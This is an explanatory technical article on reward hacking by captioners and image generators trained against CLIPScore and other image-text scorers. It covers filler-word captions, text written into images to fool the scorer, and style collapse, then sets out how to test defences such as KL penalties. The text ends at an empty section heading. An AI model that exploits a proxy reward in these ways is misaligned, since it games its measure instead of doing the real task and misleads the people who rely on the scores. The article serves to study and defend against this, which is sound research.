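# Defences against reward hacking when image-text similarity scores are used as rewards

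## How image-text scorers are used as rewards and how models exploit them

Image captioning models write a sentence about a picture, and text-to-image generators produce a picture from a sentence, called the prompt. Developers usually train both first to imitate large collections of captioned images, and then often train them further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a separate program gives it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward often comes from an *image-text scorer*, a learned model that rates how well an image and a text match. The standard example is CLIPScore, which uses OpenAI's CLIP model.

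An image-text similarity score used as a reward is a *proxy reward*, a computable substitute for a *true objective* that nobody can compute directly. The true objective might be whether a person would find a caption accurate and readable, or a picture good and faithful to its prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance on the true objective worse. In this case, also called *exploitation*, the reward rises while the quality it should measure falls. Researchers have tried five main defences: penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, stopping training early, combining several scorers, rewarding fluent text, and adding question-answering checks on the picture. Whether a defence prevents exploitation, delays it or only hides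 the symptom depends a good deal on how the scorers work and where they fail.

### CLIP and CLIPScore

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in one common version), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but this proved hard to scale. They then switched to a task they thought was easier, predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image.

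Training proceeds in batches of N image-text pairs. For every possible combination of an image and a text in the batch, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The update raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With $v_i$ for the vector of image i, $c_j$ for the vector of text j, and $\tau$ for a learned scaling constant, the loss is

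$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,c_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_j,c_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand term measures how well CLIP picks the right text for each image, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks the right image for each text. For this contrastive training, Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so CLIP had to distinguish each caption from 32,767 others, most of them about unrelated subjects.

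Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took the finished encoders, left them unchanged, and used the cosine as a grade for captions:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v) = w \cdot \max(\cos(c,v),\,0), \qquad w = 2.5.$$

The factor w only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and the values they observed ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30, for example, becomes a score of 0.75. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formal range as 0 to 2.5. More than half of that range is therefore above the scores of ordinary image-caption pairs, and nothing in the formula marks where those scores end.

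CLIPScore works well for evaluation. On one standard set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgement was 51.2 (where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, an established metric that needs human-written reference captions. On 250 private photographs that had never been online, it gave the higher score to the caption most judges preferred in 86% of cases. But the captions in these tests came from people or existing captioning systems, none of which had trained against CLIPScore. A captioner trained with CLIPScore as its reward fairly soon stops producing such captions, so these results don't show how well the score tracks human judgement during training. Hessel and colleagues mention its use as a reward only as future work.

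### Other scorers, and which of them rest on CLIP

Many experiments on defences use a different scorer. Hong and colleagues survey the available scorers. How far a result carries over from one scorer to another depends partly on how the two are related.

| Scorer | What lies underneath | What the number stands for |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, unchanged | match between image and text |
| HPSv2, PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned on human choices between images | human preference, given the prompt |
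| Aesthetic Score | a small predictor on top of CLIP's image features | attractiveness, without regard to the prompt |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a different vision-language encoder | human preference, given the prompt |
| VQAScore and similar | a language model that accepts images | probability of a particular answer to a question about the image |
| Grounding DINO | an object detector | presence and arrangement of the objects in the prompt |

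HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are *preference scorers*. The VQA-based scorers use visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, such as whether it shows what the prompt describes. Some experiments also use a text reader, which compares the letters in the picture with those in the prompt.

Findings about PickScore probably apply to CLIPScore more than findings about object detectors do, because PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model. They may not fully carry over, though, because fine-tuning on human choices adds biases, especially towards certain visual styles, and an exploit found under a preference scorer may depend on those biases.

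### Three ways a score trains a model

All three methods usually start from a pretrained model. Researchers compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the pretrained one, called the *reference model*. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), the reference model is likewise the initial model, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

**Self-critical training** is the usual method for captioners. A captioner picks one word at a time, and picking a word is a discrete step, so no gradient can flow from the score back through the finished sentence. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, got around this with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs only the reward and the probability the model gave to its own output. To raise the expected reward, the model's parameters move along

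$$\big(r(w) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w),$$

where w is a sampled caption, r(w) its reward and b a baseline. Any b that does not depend on the sampled caption leaves the average update unchanged: the probabilities of all captions sum to one, the gradient of a constant is zero, and so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. A good baseline does make the updates much less noisy. Rennie and colleagues chose the reward of the greedy caption, the one the model writes when it takes the most probable word at every step. A sample that beats the greedy caption becomes more probable, and a sample that falls short becomes less so.

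The earlier reward was CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), from UNC Chapel Hill and Adobe, replaced it with CLIPScore. It also replaced the randomly sampled caption with one found by beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step. If the beam caption scores 0.80 and the greedy caption 0.75, the gradient of the beam caption's log-probability gets a weight of +0.05. The update no longer uses human captions, which is appealing because they tend to mention only the most prominent objects, but they were also the only thing that tied the reward to normal English.

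**Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a common choice for image generators. The step from self-critical training is short. The captioner in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) already had as its baseline the mean reward of several captions for the same image (the reward was again CIDEr). GRPO does the same with a group of G images for one prompt, and then divides by the spread:

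$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ determines whether training makes image i more or less likely. Four images with scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.24 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Four images with scores of 0.218, 0.220, 0.220 and 0.222 get the same advantages. A difference that no viewer could see therefore produces a full-sized update, and if it comes from a quirk of the scorer, training reinforces that quirk at full strength.

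To apply this to a generator one needs the probability of an image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each step as a decision: the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. Flow-matching models, a newer type, normally follow a deterministic path and leave nothing to explore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added randomness to every step in a way that, in theory, keeps the overall distribution of images the same, and then maximised the average over images and steps of

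$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of a step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the images. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far in a single round of updates. The last term is a KL penalty, which grows as the output distribution $\pi_\theta$ of the model in training moves away from that of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) has a simpler objective with the same trade-off. It is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence summed over the steps, so it depends only on the score when $\beta$ is zero.

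**Direct reward gradients** train the generator without trial and error. Because pixels vary continuously and CLIP is a neural network, one can calculate how the score would change with each pixel and carry that back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. This requires a differentiable scorer, such as CLIPScore or ImageReward. DRaFT, the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), goes back through the full sampling procedure, while its variant DRaFT-K goes back through only the last K steps. According to the handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), reducing K to one makes training substantially more sample-efficient. In experiments with CLIP and aesthetic scores on the generator Stable Diffusion, DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models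 via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

Reaching a higher reward sooner has drawbacks when the reward is a proxy, because the gradient gives the direction that raises the score whether or not a viewer would see an improvement. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient methods are therefore more open to reward hacking than reinforcement learning is. Their paper leaves this as a hypothesis, but the DRaFT paper includes a suggestive exercise that produces adversarial images for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" with "cat" as the target class.

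### Why the scores can be exploited

The contrastive loss explains much of it. CLIP's only supervision is which image goes with which text (*Generative Models*, 2026). It can usually pick the right caption out of 32,768 just by detecting that the caption contains "bicycle", "street" and "restaurant". Word order rarely matters, and grammar almost never does, because the wrong captions in a batch are intact captions of other pictures, not scrambled versions of the right one. The loss therefore suggests that CLIP will treat a caption much like a bag of words, in which only the presence of each word counts, but how far this holds for a particular CLIP model is an empirical question.

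CLIPScore is sensitive to wrong nouns. When Hessel and colleagues compared true captions with copies in which one noun had been changed (for example, from motorcycle to bicycle), CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher in 87.2% of pairs. The UNC and Adobe team attribute the ungrammatical sentences of their CLIPScore-trained captioner to the lack of a language-modelling objective in CLIP's training. Radford and colleagues had designed the text encoder so that one could add such an objective, but left that for future work.

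Rewards also rely on comparisons that were rare in CLIP's training batches. CLIP learned to distinguish captions of different images, but self-critical training uses it to rank two captions of the same image, which often differ by only a few words. GRPO uses it to rank several images generated from the same prompt. CLIP's training loss does not determine the absolute level of the cosine similarity either, because adding the same constant to every similarity in a batch leaves the loss unchanged.

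Finally, scorers become less reliable away from familiar material. Hessel and colleagues found this even with captions that people or ordinary systems had written. For news photographs, CLIPScore agreed with human judges in 65% of comparisons, where chance is 50% and the older word-overlap metric METEOR reached 93%, partly because a picture alone often cannot confirm what a news caption claims. In another test, people found livelier captions more engaging than literal ones 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the literal caption the higher score 80% of the time. Optimisation takes a generator further from familiar material than either test did. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a method called GARDO, which is based on the premise that exploitation often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain. The generator drifts into regions where the scores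 are inflated and stays there.

### What exploitation looks like

In captions, the typical signs of reward hacking are repeated phrases and a string of loose scene words at the end. For a photograph of aircraft at an airport, the captioner that the UNC and Adobe team trained on CLIPScore alone mentioned the terminal window twice and ended with "motion position area motionn". Its caption for a picture of cyclists in a city street ended with "motion stance p". "Motion" appears in both endings although the pictures have little in common, which suggests that it is filler that raises the score for many images, or at least does not lower it. The same captions also include correct details that are missing from the tidy sentences of the captioner trained on CIDEr, such as fog at the airport and a blue advertisement and a red brick building in the street. Because of these gains, researchers keep using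 the reward, even though captions degenerate badly when CLIPScore is the only reward.

When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPS, a preference scorer built on CLIP, as the reward, its images developed vivid backgrounds and striking but unrealistically saturated colours. Rewards from Grounding DINO, or from a fine-tuned language model that checks the image against the prompt, led instead to plain scenes centred on the objects. Distorted shapes, such as duplicated limbs, appeared under every reward they tried. The saturation may come more from the human choices used to train HPS than from CLIP itself, but an experiment on HPS alone cannot separate the two.

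Whether a change of style counts as exploitation depends on the true objective. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures of animals doing human things, and nearly all of its samples became more cartoon-like or artistic, which nobody had asked for. They guessed that either such scenes appear mostly as cartoons in the pretraining data, or simple cartoons are easier for the scoring model to recognise. The pictures matched their prompts much better than before, but someone who wanted photographs would still consider the result a failure.

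Near-identical compositions are harder to spot, because a metric that grades one image at a time cannot detect similarity between images. Liu, He and Li describe generators that converge on the styles, layouts and colour schemes that a reward model scores highly. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore and no KL penalty. Their measures of image quality did not fall, but visual diversity collapsed.

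A generator can also exploit a scorer by writing text in the image. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts of the form "n animals", where n is a number. The model learned to write something resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One sample has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. They call this a typographic attack, in which text inside an image overrides what the image shows.

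In that experiment, LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, described the picture in words, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, compared the description with the prompt. CLIP was not used, so the turtle result is not direct evidence about CLIPScore. But there is reason to expect the same weakness, because Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned to read text in images during training, and a scorer that detects the word "six" in a picture can give credit for it.

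## How to tell prevented, delayed and hidden exploitation apart

Exploitation develops during training, so the scores of a finished model are rarely enough to show whether a defence worked. One needs to plot both r(t), the average training reward at step t, and q(t), the average score that an *independent judge* gives to the same outputs. An independent judge is a measure of quality that played no part in training and shares neither encoder nor training data with the reward. Careful human ratings are the obvious choice, but Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model in their experiments on language models, which the section on early stopping covers.

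Exploitation begins at the step where q starts to fall while r keeps rising. A defence *prevents* exploitation if q never falls, however long training runs. It *delays* exploitation if q falls later than it would have without the defence. It *hides* exploitation if q falls about as it would have anyway, and the defence improves only the visible symptom or the metric that researchers watch. An experiment can support a claim of prevention only up to the last step measured.

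The table below uses invented numbers for a captioner. Each cell lists the reward, a human quality rating out of 100, and the watched metric, in that order. The watched metric here is the percentage of captions without a repeated phrase.

| Step | No defence | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 / 64 / 97 | 0.78 / 62 / 97 | 0.78 / 62 / 97 | 0.80 / 63 / 98 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 / 50 / 80 | 0.80 / 64 / 97 | 0.80 / 64 / 97 | 0.84 / 51 / 98 |
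| 3,000 | 0.87 / 35 / 60 | 0.82 / 65 / 97 | 0.84 / 50 / 80 | 0.87 / 36 / 98 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 / 25 / 45 | 0.84 / 65 / 97 | 0.87 / 35 / 60 | 0.89 / 26 / 99 |

Defence A prevents exploitation up to step 4,000, B delays it by 1,000 steps, and C hides it. At step 2,000, A and B have identical scores, so a paper that stopped training there would report the same success for both. Someone who looked only at the reward and repetition would pick C as the best.

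Comparing runs at equal reward separates A from B more clearly than comparing them at equal steps. When B reaches a reward of 0.84, its quality is 50, the same as in the undefended run. B has slowed the rise in reward without changing what the captioner learns to write. A has a quality of 65 at the same reward, so it reached 0.84 with better captions. If a defence kept the reward from ever passing 0.80, quality would hold and the definition would count this as prevention, but a shorter undefended run might have done just as well.

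### Four ways of hiding the damage

A defence can remove the visible symptom and leave other errors in place, as C does. For example, a grammar reward can stop a captioner from repeating itself even if its statements about the picture are false. Saturated colour would also have been a poor warning sign for Hong and colleagues, whose images from detector-based training had plain scenes but distorted shapes.

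An evaluator can also share its encoder with the reward. Their errors then tend to coincide, and both scores rise together.

Sometimes training ends before the symptom appears. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000 steps, but plotted the run that used the preference scorer HPS as its reward only up to step 1,200, because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards. A researcher who had trained for 1,000 steps with the same reward would have seen HPS and aesthetic scores rise and no collapse. However, the scores for composition and agreement with the prompt dropped clearly within the plotted steps, so tracking a wider set of metrics would have given some warning.

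Finally, researchers may use the metric being exploited to choose which checkpoint to publish. In the invented table, choosing by reward selects the last row of every run. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, chose their settings by how well a retrieval model could find the right image from each caption. That was fairly safe because their fine-tuning imitated human captions and the retrieval model was not CLIP. If they had trained on CLIPScore and selected by CLIP retrieval, the same rule would have favoured the most exploited checkpoint. Selecting by an independent judge is better, but it picks the checkpoint where q peaks, so readers can't see the later fall unless the whole curve is published. The best of several noisy scores also overestimates the checkpoint's true quality on average,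 so the chosen checkpoint needs to be measured again.

### A captioner trained on CLIPScore alone

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* includes a run without any defence. The captioner trained for 15 epochs (passes through the data) to imitate human captions from the COCO dataset, then for 25 more with CLIPScore as its only reward. The table compares the resulting model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

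| Measure | Before | After | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, the reward | 0.758 | 0.860 | |
| CIDEr, overlap with human captions | 110.3 | 11.2 | |
| BLEU-4, another overlap measure | 32.5 | 6.2 | |
| CLIP retrieval at rank 1 (%) | 21.8 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| Word recall, background (%) | 11.6 | 20.8 | |
| Word recall, objects (%) | 13.0 | 26.4 | |
| Word recall, relations (%) | 19.8 | 24.9 | |
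| CIDEr against detailed human captions | 13.5 | 13.9 | |

By CIDEr the captioner is ruined, and by retrieval it is better than people. Neither verdict is reliable.

The retrieval test takes a caption, computes its cosine similarity with every image in the test pool, and counts a success when the caption's own image comes first. In the notation of the previous section, caption i succeeds if

$$\cos(v_i, c_i) > \cos(v_j, c_i) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

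The left-hand side is the reward, apart from the factor of 2.5. CLIPScore and the retrieval test both use the CLIP model ViT-B/32, so training directly optimised the similarity that decides the test. Retrieval could still have failed to improve, because a phrase that raised the similarity to all images equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Since retrieval did improve, the captions must have become more specific to their images, at least as CLIP measures it, which is consistent with the correct details in the team's samples.

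The same reasoning explains why filler does so little harm to retrieval. Suppose, as a simplification, that a caption's text vector is the sum of a content part a and a filler part f. Its similarity to image j is then proportional to

$$v_j \cdot a + v_j \cdot f.$$

If the second term is about the same for every image, it drops out of the comparison, and the content alone determines the ranking. For example, the captioner's sentences about an elephant in an enclosure and about a man cycling past a train both end in "motion stance ear stance". Because this ending suits both pictures, it doesn't help to find either one, and it barely lowers the captioner's score.

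Scrambling a caption's word order also lowers retrieval scores only a little. *ICSVR* (2023) tested models that find videos from captions. On one dataset, shuffling the words of the captions lowered retrieval at rank 1 by 6.3% on average, and reversing them lowered it by 9.1%. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) shuffled captions for CLIP ViT-B/32 itself, and its retrieval scores stayed far above chance even with every word out of place. The human score of 29.5 comes from the first of five captions that people wrote for each image. They were describing the picture, not trying to distinguish it from thousands of others, so beating them at retrieval does not make a caption better.

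Word recall misses the damage for a different reason. It does not penalise length, repetition or false words. The measure comes from FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 images for which five people each wrote phrases about the background, the objects and the relations between them. It splits each phrase into words, calculates the share that occur in the generated caption, and averages over phrases and images. For example, if the phrases are "blue car", "black car" and "green bushes", the caption "a blue car near bushes" has a recall of 67%, because it contains both words of the first phrase and one word of each of the others. Appending "black green motion stance" raises recall to 100%. The published code also matches words inside other words, so it would find "ear" in any caption that contains "near".

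The CLIPScore-trained captioner does produce false words. For a picture of a dog beside a plate, it mentioned macaroni and pasta, while two of the five human captions mention broccoli. Word recall would penalise it for omitting "broccoli" but not for adding "macaroni".

The collapse of CIDEr does not by itself prove damage, because CIDEr can fall when captions contain either nonsense or true details that no human caption mentions. Honda and colleagues scored one human caption per image against the remaining ones. These human captions got a CIDEr of 88.4, while a captioner trained with standard reinforcement learning got 127.7. When they fine-tuned that captioner to use rarer words, its CIDEr fell to 103.1, but human ratings barely changed, going from 4.42 to 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and from 4.83 to 4.84 for fluency.

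The UNC and Adobe team give this explanation for their own low scores, and it's probably partly right. But 11.2 is far below what even human captions score, though the comparison across papers is rough. The last row of the table is stronger evidence. FineCapEval also has detailed human captions, so a captioner that mentions more of the picture should score higher against them. With the CLIPScore reward alone, CIDEr barely moved, from 13.5 to 13.9, although word recall rose a good deal. Adding a grammar reward brought CIDEr to 19.3. Something in the CLIPScore-only captions, probably the broken text, was cancelling the benefit of the extra detail.

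A repetition count needs no human captions. Honda and colleagues compute the share of a caption's single words that are repeats, do the same for runs of two, three and four words, and average the four shares. Human captions average 2.4%, and the captioners they tested range from 2.6% to 4.1%. The elephant caption scores 8.8%, because 6 of its 20 words and 1 of its 19 word pairs are repeats, and no run of three or four words occurs twice. The cyclist caption has the same meaningless ending but scores 5.0%, not far above an ordinary captioner. Because the formula counts repeats within each caption separately, it does not detect a phrase that recurs across captions.

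The run therefore seems to have gained real detail but lost readability. Judging by the sample captions, the text almost certainly degenerated, but nobody measured how readers would weigh that loss against the added detail, because the study's human raters saw only captions from the version with a grammar reward. The scores also come only from the end of a single run, so they cannot be used to determine when readability began to fall or whether an earlier checkpoint had the detail without the filler.

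### Judges that share an encoder with the reward

The simplest way to try to get an independent check is to test the results with a different CLIP model. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) was an early example in text-to-3D generation, where a program shapes a 3D object until its rendered pictures match a prompt. It optimised objects with CLIP ViT-B/16 and tested them with CLIP ViT-B/32 by checking how often the test model retrieved the right caption from a rendered picture. When the scorer used for optimisation was replaced with one trained on a larger set of captioned images, the objects became sharper, but at low resolution the retrieval score did not improve significantly. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the two CLIP models were trained on the same data, which would bias the test towards objects made with CLIP.

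DreamFusion, a later method, trains objects with an image generator instead of CLIP. *DreamFusion* (2022) says that CLIP-trained methods have an "unfair advantage" in CLIP-based tests. *TextMesh* (2023) gives an idea of the size of this advantage. On 35 prompts, the CLIP-trained method CLIP-Mesh scored almost the same under three CLIP models of different sizes (100, 100 and 99), while DreamFusion scored 94.3, 97.1 and 97.1. *TextMesh* notes that this test ignores realism and 3D consistency, and adds a measure of realism, but that measure also uses CLIP features, from ViT-B/32.

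CLIP retrieval can be a reasonable evaluation metric when the model being evaluated wasn't trained against CLIP. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) compared methods that learn from an image generator, as DreamFusion does, and found that CLIP retrieval correlated well with human ratings. This is weak evidence that the metric would work for a model trained against CLIP for thousands of steps, because that training can find inputs on which CLIP and people disagree.

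Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful procedure in *Closing the Loop on the Retrievability Gap*. They trained a system that sharpens satellite images, passing gradients through a frozen image-text encoder, SigLIP-2, so that the output would still show what the encoder had found in the input. They do not count any quantity from inside the training loop as evidence, and they order their judges by distance from the training signal. Other image-text encoders of the CLIP family are the closest, and are described as "held out, not independent". Image models whose encoders never learned from text are further away, followed by object detectors and human raters. They also separate test concepts that were in the training vocabulary from those that were not.

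Their retrieval gains were seven to nine points inside the training vocabulary and two to five points outside it, which suggests that part of the gain is specific to the training concepts and part is general. Because the task is restoration, these numbers do not apply to CLIPScore rewards for captioning or generation, but the same comparison can be used there. If a defended model's gains shrink to nothing as the judges become less similar to the reward, the model has probably learned little beyond how to increase the reward.

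### Multimodal language models as judges

Many recent papers use a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, as the judge. Unlike a cosine similarity, it can assess realism, beauty and agreement with the prompt separately. But it isn't necessarily independent of the reward. Some open models, such as LLaVA, get their image features from a CLIP encoder, and OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o uses. If the reward is itself a multimodal model, the judge may have been trained on the same data and miss the same flaws.

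Results from Hong and colleagues call for caution in interpreting GPT-4o's ratings. They used GPT-4o to rate images from the generator Janus-Pro before and after training with HPS. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452 for the 1-billion-parameter version, although they describe the HPS-trained images as over-saturated and distorted. For the 7-billion-parameter version, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475. GPT-4o may have failed to detect the damage in the smaller model's images, or that model may have been so weak at first that its images became more realistic overall, despite picking up garish colours. Human ratings of the same images could show which explanation is right.

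A more direct test used 202 pairs of images, one with visible artifacts and one without. UnifiedReward, a multimodal model fine-tuned to score images, scored the clean image higher in 86 pairs, the flawed one higher in 24, and both equally in 92. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time. HPS never gave equal scores and was right in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. UnifiedReward's main weakness on this test was that it often failed to register a defect. A generator that learned to produce such defects would not lose reward under such a judge, and its flat score could be mistaken for stable quality. The test did not include GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o misses defects.

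Before relying on a multimodal judge, researchers can run the same check on it, using flawed outputs from their own undefended run. If the judge does not mark these down, its high scores for the defended run are weak evidence that the flaws are gone.

### A minimum test for a defence

A claim that a defence prevents exploitation should rest on at least five things.

1. The defended run should be longer than the undefended one. If quality falls at step 2,000 without the defence, and the defence halves the speed at which the reward rises, a defended run of 2,000 steps is uninformative. Training should continue at least until the reward reaches the level at which the undefended run failed, and then go on for a while.

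2. The comparison should hold at equal reward as well as at equal steps. If the defended model never reaches the critical reward, researchers can compare both models at the highest reward they share, and should say plainly that the defence worked by limiting optimisation.

3. An independent judge should score several checkpoints of both runs, and the rule for choosing the published checkpoint should be fixed in advance.

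4. People should rate outputs from both runs, with separate questions for separate qualities. Honda and colleagues had five raters for each of 50 images, and asked about correctness, fluency and distinctive detail. A single overall preference would blur a case like the CLIPScore-only captioner, which gained detail and lost readability. Fifty images are enough to reveal a large difference, but a rare failure could easily escape such a sample.

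5. Researchers should check for lost diversity across outputs. For image generators, the check needs several samples per prompt, because scores for single images can hold while diversity collapses, as in the Flow-GRPO experiments. For captioners, one can count distinct words and sentences over the whole test set: the reinforcement-trained captioner that Honda and colleagues started from used only 753 different words for 5,000 images, and gave four different pictures exactly the same caption. A list of the most frequent endings is worth adding, because every caption can be unique and still finish with "motion stance ear stance".

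## KL penalties toward a reference model

The most common defence makes it costly for the model in training to move away from the reference model. It assumes that a scorer is fairly accurate on the outputs the reference model usually produces and gets worse further away. A model that stays close should then find few outputs with inflated scores. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

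where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model produces output x for a given prompt or picture, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The logarithm measures how much more likely an output has become since training began, and the sum averages this over what the trained model now produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that always produced one output, to which the reference model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, would have a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

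Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where R is the score and the coefficient $\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of reward.

### The optimum and what it depends on

This objective has an exact solution, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to explain where exploitation comes from:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

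Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best distribution, one can substitute it into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when $\pi$ equals $p^*$. The ideal model is the reference model with every output reweighted by an exponential of its score. For any two outputs a and b,

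$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

This formula has no term for true quality. If the reference model is equally likely to produce two images and the scorer gives the worse one a higher score, the optimal policy is more likely to produce the worse one at every value of $\beta$.

Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model and scores 0.95, while everything else scores 0.75. The table gives the optimum for several KL coefficients.

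| β | Share of exploits | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.751 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.765 | 0.4 |
| 0.022 | about half | 0.85 | about 4 |
| 0.02 | 69% | 0.888 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.950 | 9.2 |

Most of the change happens between 0.03 and 0.02. The penalty therefore works like a threshold, located roughly at

$$\beta^* \approx \frac{\text{score advantage of the exploit}}{\ln(1/\text{its reference probability})}.$$

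The exploit stays rare if the KL coefficient is above the threshold and dominates the outputs if it is below. The scorer overrates the exploit by the same amount in both cases. Doubling the exploit's score advantage doubles the coefficient needed to keep it rare, to about 0.043. The threshold is much less sensitive to how rare the exploit is to begin with. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would only drop from 0.022 to about 0.014.

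Exploits that the reference model already produces fairly often are harder to stop. Suppose 10% of its images have oversaturated colours and score 0.80, while the rest score 0.75. At a coefficient of 0.05, where the rare exploit made up 0.5% of the output, oversaturated images rise from 10% to 23%. At 0.02, they make up 58%. A KL penalty is better suited to blocking outputs that the reference model rarely produces than to stopping a drift in style, such as the shift toward cartoons that Black and colleagues saw in their generator.

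Real training only approximates this optimum, because it ends after a limited number of updates and can't change the noise the generator starts from. The coefficients in papers also can't be compared directly with those in the table, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group before applying the penalty. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, a coefficient of 0.04 on the normalised reward is equivalent to 0.0008 on the raw score. As the images for a prompt lose diversity, their scores tend to become more alike, which weakens the penalty relative to the raw score.

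### The penalty inside a flow model

An image generator needs a version of the penalty for each denoising step. In Flow-GRPO, every step draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution. The network determines the mean, through a predicted velocity v (the direction and speed in which the noisy image should change), and the variance is fixed. Two Gaussians with the same variance have a KL divergence equal to the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The variance here is $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$, and a change in velocity moves the mean by $\Delta t\,(1+\sigma_t^2(1-t)/2t)$ times that change. Liu and colleagues therefore get

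$$D_{\text{KL}} = w_t\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2,$$

where t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). In practice one runs the frozen reference model on the same noisy image, subtracts the two velocities, squares the result and multiplies it by the weight $w_t$.

The weight varies a lot during denoising. Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = 0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which makes the weight proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same difference in velocity is therefore penalised 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, when the picture is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9. Generators tend to settle the layout early and the fine detail late, so this penalty constrains composition less than detail. That may be one reason compositions can converge even with the penalty on, but this is a guess from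 the formula.

### Heavy-tailed errors

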